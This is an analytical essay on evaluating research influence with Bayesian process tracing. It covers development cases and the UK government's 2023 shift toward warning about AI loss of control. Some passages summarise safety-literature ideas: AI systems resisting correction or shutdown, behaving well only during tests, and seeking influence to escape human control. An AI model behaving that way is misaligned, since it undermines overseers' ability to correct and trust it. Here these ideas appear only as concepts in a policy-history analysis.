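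The evidence for the last step was copied text as well. The final strategy reproduced about 650 words of the recommendations almost entirely. This text was missing from the draft that preceded IRC's study and appeared in the next one. Befani puts the chance of such copying at 1 in 100 if the paper had influence, since people can take advice without copying it at that length, and at about 1 in 100,000 if it had none. The ratio is 1,000, which gives a confidence of 0.999 that the paper had influence.

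The evaluators had most trouble with the middle step, whether IRC's researchers had used the questions in their interviews. The recommendations paper said little about method and contained no matching text. A shared file system showed that someone had last opened the questions shortly before the reported start of the fieldwork. Befani estimates the probability of this pattern at 0.75 if the researchers used the questions and 0.2 if they did not, which gives a confidence of 0.79 that they did.

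The evaluators based that 0.2 on their own experience of how researchers handle their files. Had they used 0.4, confidence would have been 0.65. Only this step is weak, so multiplying all three gives just under 0.79, almost the same as taking the weakest alone. The weakest-step rule therefore makes little difference in Amman, but it overstated confidence in Uganda, where more than one step was in doubt.

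Even if every step in Amman held, we would not know whether the toolkit mattered much. It supplied the questions, but the answers came from the people IRC interviewed, and IRC's staff turned those answers into recommendations. Another set of reasonable questions might well have led to the same 650 words. The original claim was that the toolkit influenced a city government. The evidence gives far better support to a much smaller claim, that the toolkit influenced the questions behind a study that the city government copied from.

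In Malawi, a funder wanted to know what part the Centre for Environmental Policy and Advocacy, which it supported, had played in the country's environmental policy. The evaluators first looked at two of the centre's documents, a review of policies in similar countries and a position paper, and at a rival review by the UN Development Programme. They then noticed a gap in time between an early "issues paper" by the government's consultants and the white paper that followed, during which communities and civil society groups had commented on the issues paper. The final claim credited the centre with organising or coordinating part of that consultation.

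So the claim grew to include the centre's work in bringing people together. But a funder who read only that "the centre influenced the policy" might conclude that its papers had done so. If the consultations mattered more, she would do better to fund another round of meetings than another position paper.

### Access, cost and the evaluator's own stake

The strongest evidence in these cases was internal: board minutes, emails, unpublished drafts and a record of when someone opened a file. The evaluators in Amman obtained such material because people gave them access. Befani also mentions that an attempt to apply the method with LTS International, one of the two organisations behind the Malawi evaluation, taught her about the risks of asking for normally confidential information. She advises giving special attention to trust between evaluators and the people who hold the documents.

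An evaluator should not count an organisation's refusal of access as a failed test. A body that never shows its minutes to outsiders would refuse whether or not the research had influenced it, so the likelihood ratio for the refusal is about 1. The refusal still limits what the evaluator can learn. The Ugandan team's moderate figures may reflect whom it could reach more than what the network did. Evaluators are therefore likely to report higher confidence for open institutions than for secretive ones, even if research influences both equally. Comparing grants by reported confidence would then favour those involving more open governments.

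Befani, who developed the method and so has a reason to be optimistic, tells people who commission evaluations that it needs no substantially larger resources than ordinary case studies. She also warns that it takes time to learn and that few evaluators know it, and she recalls that some who tried it gave up. The Amman study suggests where the time goes. Its evaluators compared 15 sets of interview questions with the templates and checked the recommendations against successive versions of the strategy. This work is slow but requires little mathematics, and the estimates made at the end take little time by comparison.

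IIED had a stake in both evaluations. Its own staff evaluated the Ugandan network it led, and in Jordan it tested the influence of a toolkit it had published. The Ugandan network had itself put forward the gorilla decision as an example of good practice. That is a sensible way to choose a first case for a new method, but a funder can't learn from the result how often such networks succeed, because nobody examined the decisions where the authority refused the network's requests.

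The team was at least aware of the danger. In the IIED interview, Befani asked whether the network's good opinion of the case was "just a subjective impression". The team then dropped its most flattering claim and published modest figures for the rest. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) recommended the method because it lets readers see how confident the evaluators are and why. Here, readers could see the mismatch between 0.69 and 0.73 only because the team had published both numbers instead of writing that "the evidence suggests the network played an important role".

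Using numbers gives less protection against weak evidence. In the British electricity evaluation, the evaluators wanted to know whether firms would have offered the same capacity without the government's scheme. If a firm said in an interview that it would have invested anyway, they planned to treat that as doubly decisive evidence. But the firm's answer might reflect how it wanted to appear, or whether it hoped for another scheme. By Fairfield and Charman's advice on testimony, the evaluator has observed only that the firm said so. Asking a minister whether he would have given the same speech without a particular letter would produce evidence of the same quality.

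Elsewhere in the same report, Befani offers a better way to treat interviews. A claim passes only a hoop test when the people who support it would like it to be true, but support from people who would like it to be false is a smoking gun. In Uganda, praise from network members would add very little, while their silence or doubt would damage the claim. It would be strong evidence if an official who had opposed the higher share said that the research had changed the board's mind. Evaluators can apply this rule without estimating probabilities and use it to decide whom to interview first.

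### Decisions leave better evidence than changes of mind

All of these cases ended in something an evaluator could document and date, such as a new payment to villages, a city's strategy, a national policy, the revised membership count in Ghana or the tobacco rules in Canada. None of them treated a change of outlook as the outcome.

The Ugandan chain did contain such a step, though. The network's research offered the authority a different explanation for illegal use of the park, that local people were breaking the rules partly because they felt cheated. For the research to have motivated the decision, someone on the board had to accept this explanation, and that step scored 0.69. The evidence that the network had asked for the money was much better, because the request was in a letter. In Amman, too, the steps that left copied text scored above 0.99, and the weak step depended on what researchers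 had done with a document after opening it.

The study of deforestation in Brazil comes closest to measuring a change in how people talked about a problem. In April 2009, hundreds of people from local and outside organisations met in a ranching area, and the meeting turned into a protest against environmentalists and efforts to stop deforestation. An embargo on cattle from the area began on 1 May. At a second meeting, about a month after the first, ranchers' representatives calmly discussed how to reduce deforestation. Befani puts the probability of that calm discussion at 0.6 if the pressure on slaughterhouses had changed ranchers' behaviour and 0.2 if it had not, which makes it three times as likely if the pressure had worked.

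That evidence has two strengths that are rare in cases of diffuse influence. Much the same groups spoke before and after, and the interval was so short that few other things could have happened in it. Someone studying British officials could, for example, compare two meetings of the same committee on AI, one shortly before an incident or briefing and one shortly after. But the embargo threatened the ranchers' income, so they may have changed what they said in public without changing their minds. An official has a similar reason to change his language, whatever he thinks, when his Prime Minister has just started to warn about AI.

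## What evidence could separate ideas from events and lobbying?

A change in how officials describe AI usually leaves less copied text and fewer dated documents than the decisions in Amman and Uganda did. The evidence is therefore more ambiguous, and an evaluator can easily read it the way she would like. Her best protection is to write down her hypotheses and tests before looking at the case.

### The plan comes first

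In *Of Bias and Blind Selection*, Jacobs (2019) imagined a researcher who looks for five smoking guns. Each has a 0.2 probability of turning up if her hypothesis is true and a 0.05 probability if it is false. Finding one raises her confidence in the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the hypothesis is false, she still has a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five (1 minus 0.95 to the fifth power). If she finds one and also counts the four she did not find, her confidence rises only to about 0.67. She may well leave those four out of her report, since failing a single smoking-gun test lowers confidence in a hypothesis so little.

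Jacobs examined 94 articles that used qualitative evidence, from eight leading political science journals. None reported that the evidence had failed to support its main claim, and only four pointed out any evidence against it. Editors may have rejected studies with mixed evidence, but real cases are rarely so clear. An evaluator whose client hopes to hear that its research mattered is probably under at least as much pressure to report clear support.

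Fairfield and Charman think an evaluator doesn't need to write a plan in advance. If she counts all the evidence, Bayes' rule gives her the same answer whether she thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the evidence. Jacobs accepts the logic, but replies that readers can't tell whether she counted everything, and that she may have reasons to leave some out. A dated plan lets them check. She can still follow up a surprise, as long as she reports it as a discovery and not as a test she had planned. *Preregistering qualitative research* (2023) makes a similar case for all qualitative research, arguing that a public plan lets readers see when researchers change direction without forbidding the change.

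A plan can help even when the events are long past, as long as the evaluator hasn't yet seen the evidence, such as interviews nobody has conducted or archives nobody has opened. Jacobs adds that the new evidence should be independent of what the evaluator already knows. Most people who evaluate AI policy will already have read the ministers' speeches, so the speeches can suggest hypotheses but can't test them cleanly. Asking a minister to repeat a story he has told a newspaper adds little. Jacobs also says that the evaluator should describe each test precisely, for example as "a draft from before the incident mentions loss of control" rather than "officials will show more concern about AI."

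The plan should give the exact wording of the outcome, the hypotheses and their priors, the evidence to look for, and how probable that evidence is under each hypothesis. It should also state what the evaluator will conclude if she can't find a document, because after a failed search she will be tempted to blame poor record-keeping.

### Four explanations that exclude each other

"Was it research, events or lobbying?" is a poor question to test, because all three can be true together. Zaks considers mutually exclusive explanations exceedingly rare in social science. But an evaluator can construct some by asking whether the ideas in the research contributed to the new framing and, if so, how they reached officials:

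- Events alone: officials reacted to something that happened, such as a cyberattack, and drew their own conclusions. Neither lobbying nor the research contributed.
- Lobbying without the ideas: lobbyists helped to change the framing, but with arguments that drew nothing from the research, for example about jobs or foreign competition.
- Carried ideas: the research contributed, but officials met its ideas only through lobbyists, advisers or other go-betweens.
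- Ideas met directly: the research contributed, and at least one official who shaped the new framing had read it or heard the researchers explain it.

Events may have played a part under any of these hypotheses. Otherwise none would cover a minister who was alarmed by an incident and understood it with the help of a paper, which is probably a common case. An official who read the paper and also heard about it from a lobbyist counts as having encountered the ideas directly. Rules like this are somewhat arbitrary, but they ensure that any course of events fits only one hypothesis. If the evaluator later thinks of a fifth hypothesis, Fairfield and Charman advise starting again with new priors.

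Fairfield and Charman apply this approach to presidents who promised voters protection from foreign trade and then broke the promise. Some may have believed that free trade was better for voters, while others may have wanted the personal gains it offered. The five hypotheses range from predominantly the voters' interest to predominantly personal gain, with three mixtures in between. A similar scale from mostly events to mostly ideas would give a funder a better idea of how much the research mattered. But the evaluator would have to define "mostly", and few records of a minister's thinking are detailed enough to distinguish a mixture that is 60% ideas from one that is 80%.

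### Lobbying can be a channel

Suppose a campaigner explains a paper on loss of control to an MP, who raises it with a minister. The campaigner is then part of how the paper had its effect. If the minister would have changed his mind only with both the paper and the campaigner, evidence that the campaigner mattered does not weaken the case for the paper. Lobbying is a rival explanation only if it worked without the research's ideas.

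An evaluator who treats lobbying as a rival explanation can wrongly conclude, even from a careful comparison, that a paper had no influence. To remove the effect of lobbying, she might compare only officials who attended the same campaign briefing, and find that those who had also read the paper talk about AI risk no differently from the others. But the briefing may have passed on everything in the paper to all of them.

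The table gives an example with invented probabilities. A register shows that a campaigner met the minister shortly before the minister changed how he framed AI risk. The evaluator then obtains the campaigner's briefing note, which explains loss of control and cites a paper on it. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.25, and the probabilities for the note are conditional on the meeting.

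| Hypothesis | Probability of the meeting | Confidence after the meeting | Probability of the note | Confidence after the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events alone | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Lobbying without the ideas | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Carried ideas | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Ideas met directly | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

A funder who wants to know whether the research contributed can add the last two rows. Her confidence that it did falls from 0.5 to 0.43 with the evidence of the meeting, then rises to 0.86 with the note. An evaluator who had only the register would have counted the meeting against the research, even though the meeting was probably how the research reached officials.

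Cases where lobbyists use ideas are harder to classify. A company may want a licensing law that would burden its smaller competitors, and cite the risk of losing control of AI to make the request look respectable. If the minister would have agreed anyway, the lobbying worked without the idea, whatever the briefing note contained. If the argument persuaded him, the idea influenced him through the company's lobbying, even though the company's motive was commercial.

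### What each explanation would leave behind

The next table lists six kinds of evidence and how likely each would be under the four hypotheses. "Briefing" here means any contact in which a lobbyist, adviser or other go-between raised the subject.

| Evidence | Events alone | Lobbying without the ideas | Carried ideas | Ideas met directly | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept was in print before the event | Possible | Possible | Nearly certain | Nearly certain | Easy hoop test for the research |
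| The drafters met the concept before the shift | Only by chance | Only by chance | Certain, through a go-between | Certain, from the research | Harder hoop test for the research |
| Drafts copy its unusual categories, wording or mistakes | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly likely, perhaps as the go-between worded them | Fairly likely | Smoking gun for the research |
| An official credits the research against their own interest | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, but less so | Smoking gun for the research |
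| The shift came before any briefing | Likely | Impossible | Impossible | Possible | Failed hoop test for lobbying and for carried ideas |
| The remedy matches a lobby's text | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Straw in the wind, or a smoking gun for lobbying if long passages match |

In *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, Jacobs (2013) treats the search for an earlier source as a hoop test, and adds that the source must have been prominent and credible enough to influence the people in the case. An obscure 2009 forum post about loss of control would not be enough. The test works badly for an idea that a decision-maker thought of alone, because there may be no earlier record of it.

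Showing that the drafters had encountered the concept is more demanding, but still not enough. Alastair Iain Johnston, whose work Jacobs describes, asked whether Western ideas about arms control had made China more cooperative. He found that many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes or in joint meetings and training, much of it before the policy changed, so the explanation passed its hoop test. Johnston then examined the agreements and found that China had mostly accepted those that constrained its forces little and rejected those with tight limits. He concluded that the ideas had not caused the change.

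The same check would work for AI. If a minister who has started talking about loss of control backs only measures that no company minds, he may have adopted the language because it was useful. Backing a measure that puts off investors he has been courting would be better evidence that he believes what he says. A weak measure is less conclusive, since he may have had to compromise with colleagues who disagreed. The evaluator can check the record for their objections.

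The more unusual a shared feature is, the stronger the evidence of copying. Two pupils with the same right answer may both have worked it out, but if they share an odd mistake, one probably copied. Likewise, several people could independently warn that AI might escape control, but few would independently divide the danger into the same four oddly named types or repeat the same wrong date for an experiment.

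A draft's broader vocabulary can at least show which school of thought it came from. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, wrote about misaligned superintelligence that could "disempower and wipe out humanity" and the need for an "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, wrote about builders, growth and markets. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wrote about marginalised communities and the right to refuse harmful systems.

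A draft that includes an "off switch" therefore probably drew, directly or indirectly, on people who worry about extinction, but the phrase can't show which of their many texts the drafter had read, or whether he had simply heard it on the radio. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text from each group to identify its assumptions about the future, but they did not test whether any official had read one. To narrow down the source, the evaluator would have to look for features that appear in only one text or a small group of texts, and check that nobody had used them earlier.

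The remedy a government adopts is weak evidence of lobbying influence, because the government may have its own reasons for giving a lobby what it wants. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic to examine how far groups get what they want, including groups that hardly lobby. Long passages in a government document that match a lobby's text would show that the government had used that text, but not whether the lobby's argument came from research. To find that out, the evaluator has to check whether the copied passages contain the concept from the research.

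### How the evidence can mislead

Officials may add citations after they have made a decision. Jacobs warns that politicians can pick ideas that suit what they already want to do, and can appoint experts for the same reason. A report with forty references to safety research may show only that someone asked a junior official to find support for a decision. The references are weak evidence of influence if they first appear in the last draft and the argument did not change when they were added. A minister can't have chosen an expert to justify a policy if she was appointed long before the minister wanted it.

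People who tried to influence a policy tend to think they succeeded. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguishes three ways to study influence: tracing the process, asking people who had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. He finds shortcomings in all three and recommends combining them. A researcher's account of her own influence is evidence of the second kind, so it should count for little unless documents support it. Officials may also exaggerate. Jacobs points out that politicians have reason to present their decisions as the result of good arguments rather than pressure or self-interest, and that they often keep doing so in memoirs and interviews. A minister who says a paper changed his mind makes himself look thoughtful, so his statement is not clearly against his interest.

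Officials can also adopt a phrase without its argument. In conceptual safety work, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but a minister may use it to describe a company that has lost track of its customers' data. He would then be using the research's language without having changed his view of the threat. The evaluator can check for this by looking at whether he reasons with the concept. Someone who believes that an AI system might resist correction should worry about a safety plan that relies on switching it off, and should ask whether a system might behave well only during tests.

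Jacobs used a similar test in his own work on the world's first public pension scheme, which Germany designed in 1889. Records of private meetings show officials treating pensions as insurance and never discussing the risk that a later government might raid the fund. Even opponents who could have used that argument did not mention it, and within 30 years the fund was gone. Jacobs takes this silence as a sign that the idea of insurance shaped what both sides noticed. Silence can be strong evidence only where the records are nearly complete and someone had a reason to speak. Few records of AI policy are likely to meet that standard while the people involved are still in office.

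Advisers who worked together on a speech will have discussed it since and may have settled on one account of where it came from, so their agreement may not be independent evidence. The evaluator can ask each person for details that the shared account leaves out, such as where they were when they first read the paper and what they disliked about it. If their answers are different but compatible, their accounts are more likely to be independent.

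### Where to look

Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, though the entries usually describe the subject in only a few words. In the United States, lobbyists file quarterly reports that name the issues they worked on and the bodies they contacted, but not the individual officials. These records can help to date a briefing, but they capture lobbying much better than reading, because officials don't have to register the papers they read. An evaluator who only counts entries will overstate the role of lobbying. Finding no record of a briefing also doesn't show that none took place, so it is hard to establish that officials' views shifted before any briefing.

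Information requests can reach emails and internal papers, but British departments can often withhold material about policymaking, and American agencies can protect their internal deliberations. A narrower request may help, because a department that refuses to release a briefing may still give its date and a list of recipients. That is enough to test whether the drafters had encountered the concept before the shift.

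A public inquiry can obtain documents that no evaluator could, as Britain's Covid-19 inquiry did with ministers' private messages. But inquiries usually follow disasters, and witnesses speak with their reputations in mind. Their messages from the time are better evidence than their testimony, because officials have less need to justify themselves to voters in private. Yuen Foong Khong's study of the Vietnam War, which Jacobs cites, relies on minutes and letters in which American officials repeatedly reasoned from the appeasement of Hitler and from the Korean War. Private papers can mislead too, because officials try to win over colleagues and may keep the flattering records and lose the others.

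Successive drafts are the best source if the evaluator can get them, because they can show when the framing changed. She can then focus on who had seen the text by that point. Jacobs did this for the British pension reform of 1925. Conservative ministers first planned a scheme with a large fund, but a committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they did not trust politicians to leave it alone, and ministers never considered it again. The scheme without the fund was easier to sell to voters, but the civil servants who chose it had the least interest in votes, so their distrust of politicians is a better explanation than electoral calculation. Jacobs also considers whether the civil servants were only guessing what ministers wanted, and thinks this unlikely because the ministers had proposed the fund themselves.

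Befani's rule implies that evaluators should interview people who opposed the new framing or thought the research was overrated. Oxfam's protocol also suggests interviewing "bellwethers", influential people whose jobs require them to follow many policy issues and who may have no stake in this one. Oxfam warns that questioning a campaign's targets may damage the campaign, and tells evaluators to put the campaign first and report whom they did not approach. If they did not approach the ministers themselves, they should report lower confidence in their findings.

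### Which cases to compare

The Ugandan network offered one of its successes for evaluation, whereas Oxfam chose projects at random from those that were mature or nearly finished. To learn how often its papers influence officials, a funder of safety research could likewise list every paper it paid for that was meant to reach them and choose some at random. Many will have changed nothing, and studying a few of those would show whether the steps that seem important in the successes, such as a briefing with a minister's adviser, also happened in the failures.

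Comparing officials within one government is probably most useful, because they live through the same events. In a study that Jacobs describes, Andrew Bennett asked whether Soviet and Russian leaders had learned from failed wars or had simply followed their institutions' interests. Veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the military's fiercest opponents of the war in Chechnya, even though the army as a whole stood to gain from more interventions.

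Jacobs thinks a comparison like this comes close to being doubly decisive if the evaluator can measure people's real positions, their interests and what they were exposed to. For AI, the evaluator could compare officials who had worked with safety researchers before an incident with colleagues in the same department who had not. If both groups changed their framing in the same way after the incident, events become a more likely explanation. If only the officials who had worked with researchers described the incident as a loss of control, the ideas probably mattered. Officials who chose to work with safety researchers may already have been worried, so the evaluator would need evidence of their earlier views, or a group whose managers had assigned them to that work.

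Ministers have taken up some ideas from the safety literature and ignored others that were just as easy to find, so an evaluator could compare how different ideas spread. If an idea spread only after an incident that seemed to illustrate it, the incident was probably needed. If an idea with no matching incident spread just as far, events alone would be a less likely explanation. The evaluator should choose the ideas before checking how often ministers use them, to avoid the temptation to pick a pair that supports a preferred conclusion.

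The choice of cases also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Jacobs notes that cases where ideas are most likely to matter are good for discovering how they work, but will exaggerate their influence if used to judge how much ideas matter in general. For that, he recommends cases with a wide range of outcomes. The hardest test comes from cases in which officials had a lot at stake and their interests already pushed strongly towards the decision they made. An example would be a security agency that stood to gain a larger budget by warning about loss of control, because its interests could explain the warning without the research.

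## What changed the British government's view of AI risk in 2023?

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a plan for regulating AI that dealt mainly with everyday harms, such as unfair lending decisions. By the end of October Sunak was warning that humanity might lose control of AI altogether, and he was about to host an international summit on its dangers. Between those dates, scientists issued a series of public warnings and Sunak met the heads of three AI companies. The government's internal papers would help most in explaining the change, but outsiders can still test several explanations because the official texts are public and the main dates are easy to establish.

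### How the framing changed

In March 2023, UK ministers set out their intended policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They illustrated the risks of AI with invented examples, including a fake pornographic video, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, and a credit-scoring tool that treats people differently by race or gender. They wanted to act quickly for mostly commercial reasons, so that Britain would remain among the leading countries in AI and people would trust the technology enough to use it. The white paper set out five principles, such as fairness and transparency, which existing regulators would apply, at first without new legislation. Ministers thought it "premature" to take specific regulatory action on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT.

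Seven months later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed the dangers as including chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cybercrime and, in the extreme case, people losing control of a superintelligence. He told the public not to lose sleep over this last danger and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, but argued that leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international expert panel modelled on the one for climate change.

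In 2023 the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its AI Safety Summit. The paper defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day, and sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It called loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and stated that it was not government policy.

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November with a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to it (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). The declaration gives the developers of unusually powerful systems a particular responsibility for testing them to prevent "misuse and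 issues of control".

| | White paper, 29 March | Sunak's speech, 26 October | Discussion paper, October | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Everyday harms, with a brief mention of existential risk | Weapons, terrorism, crime and, at the extreme, loss of control | Societal harms, misuse and loss of control | Misuse and loss of control of the most powerful systems |
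| Urgency | Move fast to stay competitive and win public trust | Act now, although extinction is unlikely and not imminent | Start more research now, because progress may be fast | Developers already have a strong duty to test |
| Remedy | Five principles, applied by existing regulators | A government testing institute, a summit and an expert panel, with no rush to legislate | Further research and a shared understanding of the risks | Testing by developers, and cooperation between countries |

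The contrast is easy to exaggerate. In the March white paper, ministers had already named "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" as an example of the unlikely but severe risks that a new central unit would monitor. The copy now online dates from August 2023, but its correction slip lists changes only to the consultation questions. A Cambridge researcher also quoted the line with approval in a response published by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). So the idea was in the plan from the start, but it did not affect what ministers proposed to do about foundation models.

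The government's response also changed less than its view of the threat. Sunak still refused to rush into regulation, partly because, as before, the government wanted to encourage innovation. The clearest change was in the purpose of the Foundation Model Taskforce, set up earlier that year. In March ministers described it as a way to build British capability and make sure that the country benefited from the technology. In October Sunak said that the £100 million he had put into it was more than any other country had spent on AI safety.

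The outcome to explain is that, between 29 March and 26 October 2023, the Prime Minister came to present extinction and loss of control as reasons for the government to act. Defining the outcome as government interest in AI would be too broad, because the government was already interested in March. It would also be wrong to call this the government's first mention of existential risk, since its National AI Strategy of September 2021, published more than a year before ChatGPT, said that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

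### Which causes came early enough?

The table sets out the likely causes in order. GO-Science is the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers.

| Date | What happened | What the date allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | It could have influenced everything that followed |
| 22 March 2023 | Date of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models; it made headlines about a week later | Almost certainly too late for the white paper, but early enough for May |
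| April | GO-Science began consulting experts on frontier AI | Early enough for May |
| 1 May | The press reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about its dangers | Early enough for May |
| 24 May | Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; researchers posted *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | The paper was too late for the meeting, unless a draft had circulated |
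| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence statement on extinction | Too late for the meeting, unless someone had shown it to Sunak early |
| 7 June | Sunak announced the summit | Part of the outcome |
| 18 June | The government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce | Too late for the new threat, early enough for the October remedy |
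| 6 July | Researchers posted *Frontier AI Regulation* | Too late for the new threat, early enough for the October remedy |
| 7 September | The taskforce named its advisers, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano | Too late for the new threat, early enough for the October papers |

By 24 May the Prime Minister's office had adopted the new language of "existential threats", using the phrase in a statement that day on his meeting with the company heads. Readers of the LessWrong forum noticed it at once (Panickssery, Castiglione and Nardo, 2023, *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*). But the proposed remedy had not changed. In the passage copied in that post, his office still pointed to the white paper's "agile response".

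Sunak adopted the new view of the threat within eight weeks of the white paper, and the new remedy followed over the next five months. This timing rules out some popular explanations of why his view changed. Hogarth could not have introduced the idea as chair of the taskforce, although he had published an essay in the Financial Times in April calling for a slowdown in the race towards what he called "God-like AI". The government already knew his views when it chose him in June, so his appointment is better evidence of what Sunak thought by then than of what had changed his mind.

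The two research papers could have influenced only the remedy, unless officials or company heads had seen drafts, as people in Amman had seen drafts of the city toolkit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulation or cyberattack, and for any tendency to use them. Sunak's institute later did much the same. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce them. Sunak adopted the testing but not the compulsory measures.

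Jade Leung, later the institute's chief technology officer, co-wrote both papers while she worked at OpenAI. Bengio and Christiano co-wrote the first. The people who proposed the testing were therefore close to the government by the autumn, but several worked for the companies whose models it would test. An evaluator could classify the proposal as either research or lobbying.

ChatGPT passes the timing test because it came out before the government's view changed, but other events between its release and that change pass it too. Four months after the release, ministers knew about ChatGPT, had written about systems like it and still chose the mild approach of the white paper. GPT-4, a much stronger model, came out on 14 March, probably too late to alter the white paper. Such releases may well have been necessary for the new framing, but the white paper suggests that ChatGPT alone was not enough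 to produce it within a few months.

### The meeting of 24 May

TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* gives the most detailed public account of the meeting. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying that he wanted to talk about risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why the company heads had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit.

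That account has a problem with dates. The three men did sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, the only well-known declaration that fits the description, but the Center published it six days after the meeting. The open letter of March does not fit because none of the three had signed it.

Sunak may have seen the statement before it was published. The Center must have circulated copies to collect signatures, and somebody could have passed one to Downing Street. If so, that would be strong evidence that people close to AI safety research were supplying the Prime Minister with material in May. Alternatively, the two people may have confused the meeting with a later conversation. TIME published its account after Sunak had left office, so they were recalling a meeting from more than a year earlier, and by then the statement had become the most famous document of that period. Confusion seems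 somewhat more likely, but an email with the statement attached, sent before 24 May, would settle the question.

Even if the detail about the declaration is wrong, the rest of the account may still be right. The official statement supports it, since existential threats did come up. If Sunak raised the risks himself, he had heard about them before the meeting. That would weaken the simplest version of the lobbying explanation, in which three executives convinced the Prime Minister of the danger when they met him. Earlier contact between their staff and his, or their warnings in the newspapers, could still have influenced him.

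### Had officials met the ideas?

The ideas pass the easy hoop test of predating the 2023 change, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* in 2019. The harder test is whether the drafters had come across these ideas before the framing changed.

In the footnotes of the March white paper, officials cited an overview of AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The overview was by Conjecture, a London company working on the problem, and the citation is in a passage on how developers were trying to embed "alignment theory" into their models. Officials also cited a report on the malicious use of AI and a proposal by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark for governments to monitor AI development. For the idea of tracking the computing power that companies use to train models, they cited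 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank concerned with extreme risks.

These references show that at least one drafter had found this literature before Sunak's language changed. Officials can't have added them to justify an alarming new position, because the government had none in March, and its plan for light regulation could be defended without citing work on alignment. The references don't show that the drafter read the literature closely, or that the Prime Minister or his staff ever heard about it.

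Contact between researchers and officials continued from March to October. In its response to the white paper, CSER said the Cambridge researcher hoped to advise the government on the new functions. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the department responsible for AI policy, the think tank CLTR drew attention to "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI" since March. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September for its paper on frontier AI. That work began before the May meeting, so officials were already talking to specialists when Sunak raised the subject, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether they discussed loss of control in April.

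On these findings, the hypothesis that research changed officials' views passes the harder hoop test for the department, but the test remains open for Downing Street. The findings also suggest that the ideas alone were not enough. The department had the concept of existential risk in 2021 and in March 2023, but didn't change its policy response either time. So even if research mattered, something else must explain why the same idea became urgent in May. ChatGPT, Hinton's resignation and warnings from company heads are all possible explanations, and they probably worked together.

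### What the October papers took from research

The discussion paper is the best place to look for copying, because officials set out the argument for loss of control there step by step. They first separated two ways it could happen. People might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take those decisions back, or the systems might actively seek to increase their own influence. Christiano made nearly the same division in *What Failure Looks Like*. In his first scenario, society comes to depend on systems that pursue the wrong targets, and in his second, influence-seeking systems eventually escape human control. The officials cited his essay when describing the gradual version.

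They then argued that a system would need both the disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed. They reasoned that a system might have this disposition because many unintended goals would be easier to reach if people had less control. In a footnote, they cited chapter 7 of Bostrom's book, where he argues that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They also cited Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and a paper by Richard Ngo on alignment.

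Officials who had simply been frightened by ChatGPT would be very unlikely to produce this chain of reasoning, so it is close to smoking-gun evidence that conceptual safety work influenced the discussion paper. The acknowledgements add to this evidence by showing that Christiano and Bengio both reviewed the text. The paper also cites several works that were still unpublished, including one by Tom Davidson and two co-authors, and officials can usually cite an unpublished paper only after hearing about it from someone who knows its authors.

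The officials drew on both sides of the dispute about catastrophic risk. Their reviewers also included Arvind Narayanan and Sara Hooker, who are more sceptical about predictions of catastrophe. The officials cited Emily Bender's argument that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Sunak's remark that some experts think loss of control will never happen reflects the same dispute. A campaigner's briefing would probably have left the dispute out, so the officials had probably read the literature, or at least consulted people who knew both sides.

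But this is evidence about a paper published in October. If Sunak had become worried in May for reasons unrelated to research, his officials would still have had to write something for the summit and would have turned to the same experts. The discussion paper is therefore good evidence of where the government's detailed account of loss of control came from, but much weaker evidence of why the Prime Minister wanted one.

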